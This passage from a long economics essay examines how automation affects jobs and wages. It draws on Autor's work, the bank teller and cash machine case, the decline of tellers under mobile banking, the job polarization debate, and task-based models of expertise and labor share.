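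The calculation exaggerates how freely people choose. Few employers offer a 17-week year at the usual weekly rate, and someone who wanted to live as people did in 1915 would have trouble finding housing or medical care of that standard at its old price. Still, few workers would probably take the offer. Autor acknowledges that people have used some of their gains to work fewer hours and retire earlier, but he doubts this means their wants are satisfied, because they spend much of their free time shopping, traveling, dining and getting medical care.

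Another of Autor's arguments is weaker. He infers that consumption has largely kept pace with income because the share of people in paid work has generally risen over the past century. But he also uses growing consumption to explain why so many people have jobs, so the number of jobs can't be independent evidence that consumption kept pace.

In another footnote he compares the growth of wants to the "coal paradox" of William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that greater efficiency would increase the use of coal. Autor describes this as efficiency in mining coal, although Jevons's best-known argument is about burning it. The argument about burning is the closer parallel, with labor in place of coal. An engine that needs half as much coal for the same work raises total coal use only if demand for that work has an elasticity above one, which is the a¹⁻ᵉ rule again. Autor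 draws the weaker conclusion that people consume more goods and services when producing them becomes more efficient, which requires only an elasticity above zero. Total hours of work will still fall unless consumption grows at least as fast as output per hour.

Autor made the same argument in a 2016 TED talk, published as *Will automation take away all our jobs?* (2017). He said the O-ring principle determines what kind of work people do, and a "never-get-enough principle" determines how many jobs there are. Technology can put people out of work in any one industry, he said, but it has never done so across the whole economy, because people invent new things to want. His examples included air conditioners, mobile phones, extreme yoga and Pokémon GO.

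Autor also imagined an economist from the future telling an Iowa farmer in 1900 that most farm jobs would disappear, and asking what everyone else would do. The farmer could not have named app development or radiology. This is a good reply to people who expect mass unemployment because they can't imagine what the new jobs would be. But it gives no reason to expect new jobs, since the farmer would have been just as unable to name them if they had never come.

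### Losses and gains in 19 countries

In *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, Autor and Salomons (2017) tried to measure these effects by comparing employment in industries that became more productive with employment elsewhere, using data from 19 countries over more than 35 years. Employment fell in industries where output per worker rose. National employment still tended to grow with national productivity, because gains in one sector, especially services, were associated with job growth in others. The net effect was small, a few percent of employment over three decades. Most employment growth was associated with population growth.

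Their 2018 paper traces the gains in more detail. It measures technical progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labor and capital doesn't account for. An industry's employment affects its own measured productivity, so Autor and Salomons used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries. They then added up the predicted effects on total employment, in log points a year (one log point is roughly 1 percent):

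| Source of the effect | Log points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising productivity in the industry itself | −0.22 |
| Rising productivity among its suppliers | +0.35 |
| Rising productivity among its customers | +0.05 |
| Higher national income | +0.30 |
| Net effect | +0.48 |

Over 37 years, the loss is about 8 percent of employment and the net gain is about 18 log points. The supplier effect also works through prices. When telecommunications or wholesale trade becomes more efficient, the businesses that buy from it face lower costs and hire more people.

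The two papers agree on the direction of the effect but disagree widely on its size, so it would be unwise to rely on either estimate. Jesus Felipe of the Asian Development Bank and three colleagues go further, concluding in *The Relationship between Technical Progress and Employment* (2020) that neither paper sheds light on the question. They point out that employment growth, by definition, equals output growth minus the growth of output per worker, but the 2017 regressions relate employment to output per worker and omit output. In the 1970s, output per worker grew by 2.2 percent a year in Germany and employment by 0.5 percent. In South Korea the figures were 4.1 and 6.3 percent. Productivity growth looks good for jobs in this comparison because Korean output was growing by over 10 percent a year. Adding output to the regression doesn't help, because the regression then merely reproduces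 the definition. Felipe and colleagues raise a related objection to total factor productivity.

This objection goes too far, because higher output is how productivity is supposed to create jobs, and a regression that held output fixed would remove the effect it was meant to measure. The objection is valid where output grew for other reasons. Autor and Salomons partly addressed this in 2018 by using other countries' productivity, but their estimate of the income effect is still exposed to the problem. They estimated that effect by relating each industry's employment to growth in the rest of the national economy, whatever had caused the growth. A country with a fast-growing workforce will show more output and more jobs together even if productivity had nothing to do with it. Without the income effect, the net gain shrinks from 0.48 to 0.18 log points a year, which is still positive.

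They also found that rising productivity lowered labor's share of value added in the industries where it occurred and that, unlike with jobs, no other channel made up the loss. The predicted fall over the whole period was about 6 percentage points, from an average of about 67 percent. They add that total factor productivity captures every kind of improvement, so their estimates can't isolate the effect of automation, let alone AI or robots.

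### When buyers want more and sellers don't need people

In all these cases, making the extra output still required workers. The weaving mills hired because each additional yard of cloth still took 2 percent of the labor it once had, so making fifty times as much cloth would have kept every weaver busy. If cloth had taken no labor to make, higher demand for it would not have employed anyone. Bessen makes the same point about AI, writing that if machines completely replace people in an occupation, demand for its output "no longer affects employment because there isn't any demand for humans".

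There is little historical evidence on that case. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because another technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

Employment can also collapse well before automation is complete, even if demand for the product is never saturated. Suppose again that wages are half of a product's cost, and that demand is very elastic (e = 3). Halving the labor per unit raises employment by 19 percent, but cutting it to a tenth leaves employment 40 percent below where it started, and cutting it to a hundredth leaves it 92 percent below. The price can't fall below the cost of machines and materials, so sales nearly stop growing while the labor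 in each unit keeps shrinking. The simple a¹⁻ᵉ rule doesn't account for this limit, because under it the price falls to zero along with labor. Bessen limits his analysis to the next ten or twenty years because after that, markets that are elastic today may be saturated and AI may be able to replace people completely in many more occupations.

When consumers spend their savings in another industry, they create demand for labor there only if that industry still uses people to do the work. In Baumol's example, hairdressing employs more workers because people have to cut the hair and can't work much faster. If a machine could do it, richer customers would buy more haircuts, but barbers would benefit only if they were cheaper than the machine or if customers would pay extra for a person.

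## Bank tellers and cash machines as the test case

Autor used cash machines and bank tellers as his contemporary example of automation complementing labor. Unlike the barber in Baumol's example, who faces no competition from machines, tellers lost their most common task to a machine, yet their number still rose for a while. Economists still retell the story, as Schickling did in *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026).

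A bank on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, according to Conversable Economist. By Autor's figures, the number of machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, though Conversable Economist says it reached 100,000 in 1990. The number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although many people, including President Obama in 2011, assumed that cash machines were replacing them.

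Autor took the case from Bessen (2015), whose article *Toil and Technology* gives two reasons why cash machines did not eliminate teller jobs. A bank with cash machines needed fewer tellers to run a branch, so branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time handling cash, so they could get to know customers and sell them financial products, which banks call relationship banking. Cheaper branches correspond to the fourth step of Autor's argument, in which cheaper output creates demand for labor, and relationship banking corresponds to the second, in which the remaining tasks gain value.

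### Fewer tellers in more branches

Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Multiplying the two changes gives the number of urban tellers in 2004 relative to 1988:

13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93

Urban teller jobs therefore fell by about 7 percent. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the number of tellers constant. Bessen, quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, starts from 21 tellers per branch, which makes the fall about 11 percent. On these figures, the new branches offset most, but not all, of the jobs lost because each branch employed fewer tellers.

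The national increase must have come from other years or other places. Bessen noted in his 2016 study that total bank employment surged until the early 1980s, fell through the 1990s and then grew again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 552,860 teller jobs in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* and 607,960 three years later.

Some retellings start in 1970, which makes the growth in teller jobs look much larger. Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, puts the number of tellers that year at just under 300,000. If that count is comparable with Autor's, the number of tellers grew by about 200,000 in the 1970s, when cash machines were still scarce, and by only 50,000 over the next thirty years. Autor pointed out that the labor force grew faster than the number of tellers over those thirty years, so tellers shrank as a share of American employment.

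Banks also had reasons to open branches that were unrelated to cash machines. Many states relaxed their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s, and both Autor and Bessen mention deregulation as a cause. The end of ceilings on deposit interest also pushed banks to compete for customers, partly by offering cash machines. Deregulation may therefore have encouraged both the machines and the branches, in which case the rise in both is weak evidence that one caused the other.

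The effect of the machines depends heavily on how many branches banks would have opened without them, which nobody knows. The table assumes that, without cash machines, a branch would still have needed 20 tellers in 2004.

| Growth in urban branches without cash machines, 1988–2004 | Effect of cash machines on urban teller jobs |
|---|---|
| None | −7 percent |
| 20 percent | −23 percent |
| 43 percent | −35 percent |

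Under this assumption, cash machines could have raised urban teller employment only if the number of branches would otherwise have fallen by more than 7 percent. The assumption, and therefore the table, may overstate the number of jobs lost to cash machines, because banks had other ways to economize on tellers and may have opened smaller branches once the law let them open more.

When cotton cloth became cheaper, people bought much more of it. Bessen says that banks opened new branches to compete for market share, so demand for tellers grew somewhat differently. If one bank opens a branch to win customers from another, and the other does the same, tellers get work even if nobody does any more banking. These jobs last only as long as a nearby branch is a good way to attract customers.

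Autor warned that the teller example "should not be taken as paradigmatic", but Bessen wrote in 2016 that it "may be more a representative example than an exception". Bessen added that barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 percent while the number of cashiers grew, and that software took over some of paralegals' work on legal documents while their numbers grew too. Autor's caution seems better founded, because shops and law firms, like banks, could have been expanding for other reasons.

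### What happened to the teller's job

The O-ring model predicts that tellers should have become more valuable at the tasks cash machines did not take over. Bessen thinks this happened, because the machines could not meet many customers' needs, especially those of small businesses. Autor added that a teller who can count currency but can't do relationship banking "is unlikely to fare well at a modern bank".

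The job changed, but apparently not by much. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description from August 2026, tellers still mostly accept cash and checks, answer questions about accounts and balance the drawer at the end of the shift. They may also recommend a loan or a savings product, but they refer interested customers to other staff. Banks typically ask for a high school diploma and train new tellers briefly on the job.

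Pay is a more direct test, since banks should pay more for workers who have become more valuable, unless plenty of other people can do the same work. Tellers' mean hourly wage was $9.97 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and $12.27 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Wages rose 23 percent, while consumer prices rose about 25 percent. By May 2023 the bureau put the mean at $18.68, up another 52 percent, and prices rose about 35 percent over the same period.

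Tellers' real pay was roughly flat during the years when automation was supposed to be helping them, and it rose after their numbers had begun to fall. Lewis mentions some evidence that banks have been hiring more tellers with college degrees at higher wages, which would fit a smaller group doing harder work. But pay was also rising in other low-wage jobs. In the year to May 2023, pay rose 5.9 percent for fast-food cooks and 3.5 percent for tellers (CU Times, 2024).

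An early study of one bank, Banker and Kauffman's *Case Study of Electronic Banking at Meridian Bancorp* (1991), also fits poorly with a simple story of complementarity. It found that teller labor was less efficient at branches with a cash machine, possibly because the machine took the quick withdrawals and left tellers with slower business. That business could still have been worth more to the bank, so the result doesn't refute Bessen's account.

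### Mobile banking

David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, accepts that tellers survived the cash machine and argues that mobile banking then removed the reason for branches. He argues in his subtitle that "There's a lot more to replacing labor than just automating tasks". A cash machine took over one task in a branch that still needed people for the others, whereas a customer with a phone can deposit a check or move money without going to a branch. By Oks's figures, the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022.

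Phones gave customers less reason to visit the branches where tellers did relationship banking. The tellers' skill at it lost value even though no machine had acquired that skill. This differs from the case in which a machine masters the last human task.

Oks's starting figure is far below the 550,000 tellers that Autor gives for the same year. Other counts agree that the number fell, but not on the level:

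| Who is counted | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teller jobs reported by employers (BLS) | 544,150 (2011) | 340,820 (2023) | −37 percent |
| Tellers in household data (Data USA) | 397,607 (2014) | 248,195 (2024) | −38 percent |
| Full-time tellers only (Oks) | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) | −51 percent |

Part-time work explains some of the gap, because employers report every teller job and Oks counts only full-time tellers, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. BLS counted about 352,000 teller jobs in 2022. If part-time work were the whole difference, fewer than half of tellers would have been full-time, yet BLS says most of them are. The household data published by Data USA, a website that compiles official statistics, are also well below the employer count. People in households describe their own main job, while employers classify each position they fill, so a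 person with the title "relationship banker" may be a teller in one count and not in the other.

Oks's estimate that teller employment fell by half is the steepest available. A fall of between a third and two-fifths over ten or twelve years is probably a safer figure. Autor's data ended in 2010, so his 2015 essay used tellers as an example just as the evidence was starting to count against his argument.

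The timing fits Oks's explanation only in part. Employers reported 607,960 teller jobs in May 2007, the month before the first iPhone went on sale. About a tenth of those jobs had gone by 2011, when few people yet banked by phone. The financial crisis is an obvious alternative explanation. Banks also had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, so the first losses probably came from banks employing fewer tellers in each branch. The complementarity inside the branch depended on a steady flow of customers and could weaken while the branch was still open.

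The best causal evidence on mobile banking concerns branches rather than tellers. *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) compared counties that got 3G coverage at different times, since 3G was the mobile network technology that made banking by phone practical. Phone companies might have built first in places where banks were changing anyway, so the study also used differences in lightning frequency, which affected coverage for reasons unrelated to banking. Frequent strikes make networks expensive to maintain, which slowed construction.

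Once 3G fully covered a county, the number of branches fell by 1.4 percent. Counties with younger populations lost more than twice as many branches as older ones. Banks that had relied least on branches cut their networks by 4 percent, while the others cut much less and charged higher prices to customers who still wanted a branch. Meanwhile, the number of banks serving a covered area rose by 2.7 percent. Koont's *Essays on Digital Banking* similarly finds that banks operate without branches in more markets after adopting digital platforms.

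This supports Oks's mechanism but not the size of the effect he attributes to it. If tellers per branch had stayed the same, a 1.4 percent fall in branches would have removed about 7,600 of the 544,150 teller jobs that existed in 2011, but employers cut roughly 203,000 over the next twelve years. The full effect of mobile banking is probably much larger than 1.4 percent, because a comparison between counties misses closures that happened everywhere at once, for example after a national bank improved its app. It also misses tellers who lost their jobs in branches that stayed open. But nobody seems to have measured the effect of either cash machines or mobile banking on total teller employment with a method that rules out other explanations.

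Even the loss of all teller jobs would not refute Autor's claim about the economy as a whole, because a count of tellers can't show whether the money saved on branches created work elsewhere. The case does test the narrower idea that people in an automated occupation can keep their jobs by moving to the tasks the machine leaves. Tellers did this for a few decades, with help from deregulation.

BLS expects the decline to continue at a slower pace, from 339,200 tellers in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035, a fall of 13 percent. It expects fewer customers to visit the teller window and banks to need fewer tellers per branch. Video kiosks, for instance, let one teller serve customers at several locations, and newer cash machines can issue debit cards.

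Banks could make most of these cuts without laying anyone off. BLS projects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work, so a bank can shrink its staff by leaving some of them unfilled. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. Much of the loss has therefore probably fallen on people who would once have started their careers as tellers, and who now resemble the worker the congressman described in 1961, the one who is not hired.

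## Which workers gain and which lose

Bank tellers did the tasks that cash machines did not take over, but their real pay barely changed as the machines spread. Autor explains such outcomes with three conditions. Workers gain most when they do tasks that the machine complements, when demand for the output grows a lot as prices fall or buyers' incomes rise, and when few newcomers can do the same work.

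### The excavator and the real estate broker

Automation can hurt workers whose main task a machine takes over. Autor's example is a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator. An excavator moves far more earth in an hour than a person can, so an hour of driving one can be worth more than an hour of digging, and the driver's pay can rise. The shovel expert competes with the machine and will generally earn less as excavators spread. Both people may work on the same site, so average pay for "construction workers" would combine the driver's gain with the shovel expert's loss.

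Autor illustrates the role of demand by contrasting farming, which shed workers as it became more productive, with health care, where people have spent a growing share of their income as technology has improved. Better tools therefore tend to create more work for people in medicine.

Autor illustrates the effect of newcomers with a 2003 study of American real estate brokers by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti. When house prices rose, so many people became brokers that average earnings did not rise. Suppose 100 brokers in a town sell 1,000 houses a year at a commission of $5,000 each, so that each broker earns $50,000. If house prices double, the commission doubles too, because it is a fixed percentage of the price. With no new brokers, each would then earn $100,000. But if another 100 people get a license and the town still sells 1,000 houses, each broker sells half as many and earns $50,000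 again. Newcomers would compete away a gain from automation in the same way. Autor regards the brokers as an extreme case and expects newcomers to reduce most gains without eliminating them.

### Abstract, routine and manual tasks

Autor applies the conditions to the whole economy using a classification from his 2003 paper with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Tasks are *routine*, whether or not they are boring, if they follow procedures understood well enough for a programmer to write them down. Examples are simple bookkeeping, filing and repeating one motion on an assembly line. *Abstract* tasks need problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion, and are typical of professional, technical and managerial jobs. *Manual* tasks need people to adapt to a situation, recognize what they see and hear, and deal with others in person, as cleaners, home health aides and waiters do. Despite its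 name, the manual category excludes assembly work done by hand, which counts as routine.

Computers replace people in routine tasks, and the three conditions suggest what happens in the other two groups.

| Kind of work | Effect of computers on the work | Demand for the output | Entry of newcomers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Strong complement | Grows strongly | Slow | More jobs and higher pay |
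| Routine | Substitute | Of little help to displaced workers | Of little relevance | Fewer jobs |
| Manual | Little direct effect | Responds little to price, strongly to income | Easy | More jobs, with pay held back |

Abstract work meets all three conditions. A lawyer or doctor with a computer spends less time finding information and more time interpreting it. Training takes five to ten years, and Americans were slow to respond to the rising rewards for a degree. Among men with less than ten years' experience, the college-educated worked about 40 percent of the hours in both 1975 and 2005. Among women, the share rose from 42 percent in 1982 to 53 percent in 2005. Both shares then rose quickly, reaching 52 percent for men and 62 percent for women in 2012.

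The effect on manual workers is harder to predict. Richer households buy more cleaning and restaurant meals, which creates jobs, but most adults can do this work with little training. Baumol argued that pay for such work must still rise with incomes elsewhere, or people would leave for better jobs. His argument assumes that better jobs are available. If computers are reducing the number of office and factory jobs that a cleaner might have moved into, the people who used to hold those jobs may become cleaners instead.

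### The shrinking middle

Employment followed this pattern closely. In 1979, four middle-skill groups (sales, office and administrative work, production work, and operators and laborers) made up 60 percent of American jobs outside farming. Their share fell to 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Managers, professionals and technicians gained share, as did service occupations such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care, whose share had been flat between 1959 and 1979.

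Autor also reproduces figures by Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons for 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010. Middle-wage occupations lost employment share in every country, from 4.9 percentage points in Portugal to 14.9 in Ireland, while low-wage and high-wage occupations both gained. A common cause is likely because so many countries moved in the same direction, and computers are a good candidate. But imports and changes in how firms spread production across countries could produce a similar pattern, and Autor grants that no single cause explains the large differences between countries.

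Automation has not always polarized employment. Between 1940 and 1980, machines removed hard, poorly paid work while middle- and high-paid jobs grew. Farm work's share of American employment fell by almost 4 percentage points per decade, the share in professional, technical and managerial work rose by about 3, and clerical and sales jobs also grew. After 1980, clerical and sales work began to shrink.

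In the 1990s, when employers were short of workers, pay grew much faster in the lowest-paid occupations than in the middle. Between 1999 and 2007, those occupations added jobs faster than any others, yet real wages fell in roughly the lowest-paid 15 percent of jobs, ranked by their 1979 pay. Autor's "strong hunch" is that wages fell because workers who had lost middle-skill jobs, or could no longer find them, crowded into manual work. Autor (2024) points out in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* that the real wages of Americans without a college degree declined after 1980 even though their relative supply was falling, so demand for their work must have been falling faster.

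### The dispute over polarization

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), three economists at left-leaning Washington think tanks, center their critique on the wage figures. They argue that technology cannot explain the growth of wage inequality since the late 1970s. The explanation fails especially in the 2000s, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Technological Change and Occupational Trends Do Not Explain Wage Inequality*. In *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States*, Mishel reasons that if computers had raised demand for low-wage service work, faster job growth at the bottom should have brought faster wage growth there, but the opposite happened. Schmitt complains in *Job polarization in the 2000s?* that supporters of the theory had offered no evidence that it worked in that decade.

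The critics also dispute the job counts. In their data, low-wage service employment started growing only in the 2000s. Growth in high-skill jobs had slowed by then, so Mishel denies that the decade was polarized. These claims imply that high-skill and low-wage service jobs never grew strongly at the same time.

Autor replies that the critics' late start date for service job growth conflicts with all the other work he knows of that uses contemporary occupation codes, including the government's own tabulations. The Census Bureau keeps revising its list of occupations, so any comparison over a long period requires judgment about which old occupations match which new ones, and he finds that the critics' adjustments produce odd results. He considers the evidence on the number of jobs unambiguous. He concedes a good deal on wages, writing that the main issue is how far shifts between occupations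 help to explain wage inequality.

Autor's claim about jobs is better supported than his critics', at least before 2000, because several research teams found the same thing with different data. On wages, the critics fairly object that low-end pay alone can't confirm or refute the theory. Under the theory, higher demand can raise that pay, as in the 1990s, or fail to because newcomers arrive, as in the 2000s, so a test must also measure where the newcomers came from. Autor cites studies of such moves, but his essay doesn't estimate how much they lowered pay.

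Another objection is to ranking whole occupations by average pay. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality?*, Hunt and Nunn instead sorted individual American workers into fixed bands of real hourly pay. The share of workers in the middle has fallen since 1973, as in Autor's figures, but the share at the top grew strongly and the share at the bottom fell slightly. This is compatible with growth in service occupations, since some service workers earn middling wages and some people in better-paid occupations earn very little. It also reflects the use of fixed bands, because general wage growth lifts people out of the bottom band even if their relative position is unchanged. Still, the result makes it misleading to describe polarization as a growing number of Americans on low pay.

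### Autor's forecast

Autor predicted that polarization was "unlikely to continue very far into the foreseeable future." He reasoned that many middle-skill jobs mix routine technical tasks with tasks that need a person. A phlebotomist, for example, follows a procedure and also has to calm frightened patients. Autor conjectured that employers could not automate the technical tasks and leave workers only the low-skill ones without a substantial drop in quality. He expected a significant number of these mixed jobs to persist in health care, the skilled trades and some clerical work, but worried that American schools and training programs might not prepare enough people for them.

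Polarization seems to have stopped, though mostly for other reasons. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), found that employment had shifted from low-paid and middle-paid occupations toward highly paid ones. Growth in low-paid service jobs had stalled. Science, technology and engineering jobs had increased their share of employment by more than half since 2010, and retail sales had lost about a quarter of its jobs in a decade. Autor counted sales as middle-skill work, so middle-skill employment was still shrinking when low-paid service employment stopped growing. The study came too early to settle how generative AI is affecting young workers in the jobs most exposed to it.

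In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew showed that pay rose fastest after the pandemic for low-wage workers, especially young people without degrees, which reversed a substantial part of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. They attribute much of this to a shortage of workers, which made it easier to leave a badly paying employer for a better one. The episode resembles the 1990s and fits Autor's view that pay in manual work depends heavily on how many people are competing for it. It only weakly supports his forecast, because the forecast relied on the mix of tasks within middle-skill jobs.

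Autor was right about the direction of change but probably wrong about how it would happen, partly because his three-way classification assigns each kind of work one typical outcome. Some jobs full of routine tasks have become much better paid while others have become worse paid, and the classification alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both direct traffic to prevent collisions. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) puts the median earnings of American crossing guards at $36,370 a year and those of controllers at $137,380. Nearly any adult can quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while few people can do a controller's job.

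In his 2015 essay, Autor largely took the ease of entering a job as given. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson argue that automation changes who can enter. If machines take over a job's simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take over the difficult tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls.

The model has two main assumptions. A worker can do every task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. Jobs bundle tasks together, so anyone who holds a job must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do. Each job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that any person can do and machines can't.

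In a simple example, there are ten occupations, numbered by the difficulty of their hardest task, and ten workers at each of ten levels of expertise. Harder jobs pay more, so everyone takes the hardest job they qualify for. If machines can do tasks up to level 3, the thirty least expert workers do only generic tasks, and they spread over occupations 1 to 3 until all three pay the same.

Now machines become able to do level 4 tasks:

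- In occupations 5 to 10, machines take over one more supporting task. Each worker spends more time on the harder tasks and produces more, and pay rises.
- In occupation 4, machines take over the task that kept other people out. Workers from occupations 1 to 3 move in, employment rises above ten, and pay drops to the level of generic work.

Output always grows in this model, but some workers always lose, in this case those who had learned level 4 tasks. An occupation's pay therefore rises as automation approaches its hardest task and drops suddenly when automation reaches it, much as the office worker's pay does in Gans and Goldfarb's model. The least expert workers gain a little, because everyone else's higher output raises the value of theirs.

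Slides for a 2026 course at MIT (2026) summarize the two cases for a job that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| | Machines take the expert tasks | Machines take the simple tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Pay | Stays level or falls | Rises |

Automating a task can help one worker and hurt another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but the skilled part of an editorial assistant's job. Software that proofreads would free the professor for harder work and weaken the assistant's position.

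### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In their main example, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations that looked equally vulnerable to computers in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked goods against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Software took over the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them to solve problems and make decisions. Scanners and inventory systems took over the harder part of the inventory clerks' work, mainly tracking and pricing, and left them to count, stock and weigh goods.

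| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

These figures are hard to explain by demand alone. If employers had wanted more inventory clerks, for example to staff the growing warehouses of online retailers, they would have had to pay more. When employment rises and pay falls, the number of people able or willing to do the work has usually grown.

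The accounting clerks are a less clear case. In the model, automating simple tasks leaves the hardest task unchanged, so nobody who qualified before is shut out. Employment in occupations 5 to 10 stays at ten and falls only relative to occupation 4. The model therefore can't explain by itself why half a million accounting clerks' jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them, but they exclude this possibility by assuming that demand for every occupation's output has an elasticity above one. Bessen's history of textiles and steel gives good reason to doubt that this assumption always holds.

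Average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. Suppose five clerks earn $10 an hour and five others, who are more skilled, earn $16, for an average of $13. If three of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises to $14.29. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real raises and found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

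### Estimates for 303 occupations

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task is by the rarity of the words in its official description. They reasoned that people use a specialist term only when plain words would take much longer. "Luminance", for example, is about a thousand times rarer than "color", so it counts as more expert. They then compared the tasks listed for each of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings.

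The measure is clever but rough. It rates dental assistants as more expert than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. It also underrates managers, whose official tasks include vague ones such as finding ways to "improve efficiency". The matching can also mislead, as with file clerks, for whom punching data onto cards counts as a removed task and entering data into a computer as a new one, although many people would call this the same task with a better machine.

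Occupations that require more expertise pay more. In their essay, Autor and Thompson write that one standard deviation of extra expertise goes with 16 to 31 percent higher pay after controlling for education and broad type of occupation. But in their journal article, they report those figures without the controls. With both controls, the difference was about 7 percent in 1980 and 12 percent in 2018.

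The more important estimates concern changes between 1980 and 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with about 18 percent higher wages. But a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade went with about 5 percent fewer jobs, if the number of tasks stayed the same. Separately, occupations with 10 percent more tasks had about 14 percent more jobs and 3 percent higher pay. Pay therefore depended on which tasks a job gained or lost as well as on how many.

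But a change of one standard deviation is very large. In clerical and administrative work, where expertise rose fastest, the average increase was about 0.03 standard deviations per decade, or 0.12 over the whole period, which implies a wage gain of about 2 percent. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the differences between occupations in wage growth and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. They probably matter a great deal for some occupations, such as the two kinds of clerk, but explain little of the change in American wages overall.

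These comparisons also can't show whether automation caused the changes. To test that, Autor and Thompson calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, which made up about two-thirds of the tasks removed after 1977. Pay tended to rise in jobs where the routine tasks had been the simple part and to fall where they had been the expert part. This is good evidence for the part of the theory about pay, and it helps explain why wages did not fall in all routine jobs.

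The evidence on employment is much weaker. Across all the occupations in this test, the estimated effect is close to zero (−0.016, with a standard error of 0.040). It becomes large and statistically significant (−0.163) only when Autor and Thompson drop four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. Dropping them makes the estimate ten times larger but hardly changes the standard error, although Autor and Thompson say it makes the estimate more precise.

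Employment in the four occupations collapsed, which Autor and Thompson attribute almost entirely to automation and trade. They acknowledge that these cases contradict their model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks machines can't do. Typists, mail carriers and bank tellers are missing from the test for a related reason. The classifier labelled all of their 1977 tasks as routine, which left no work whose expertise Autor and Thompson could measure.

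## New kinds of work

Some of the tasks that occupations gained after 1977 had never existed before, and some occupations were themselves new. Autor's 2015 essay mentions this only in a footnote citing economist Jeffrey Lin's study of new job titles. Autor has since made new work a large part of his explanation of why automation has not left people without jobs.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, concede that economists' usual dismissal of the lump-of-labor fear is "not as ironclad as it may appear". Demand for labor grows as fast as productivity only if the labor share stays constant, and the American share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. Machines taking over tasks could explain the fall, but that alone would lower the share in every period and confine people to ever fewer kinds of work. The share has both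 risen and fallen over the decades, and the variety of work has grown, so something must also be adding tasks for people.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and sales, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each one. They arrange the tasks on a line so that people's advantage over machines grows along it. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line at N. Automation moves I forward. New tasks move N forward, and because the line always has a length of 1, the oldest tasks, which machines do, drop off the other end.

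If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, every task receives the same share of value added, and

labor share = N − I

Suppose machines do 40 of 100 tasks and people do 60, so the labor share is 60 percent. If machines take over ten more tasks, the share falls to 50 percent. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old machine tasks, the share returns to 60 percent.

For other elasticities the formula is

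labor share = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − Γ)/Γ × (r/w)¹⁻ˢ)

where s is the elasticity of substitution, w and r are the costs of labor and capital adjusted for their productivity, and Γ is the share of tasks that people do, weighted by how productive people and machines are at them. Automation lowers Γ, which lowers the labor share whatever the value of s. That is why automation alone always reduces labor's share of an industry's income in this model. A higher or lower w can also change the share, but most estimates of s are a little below one, so this effect is small.

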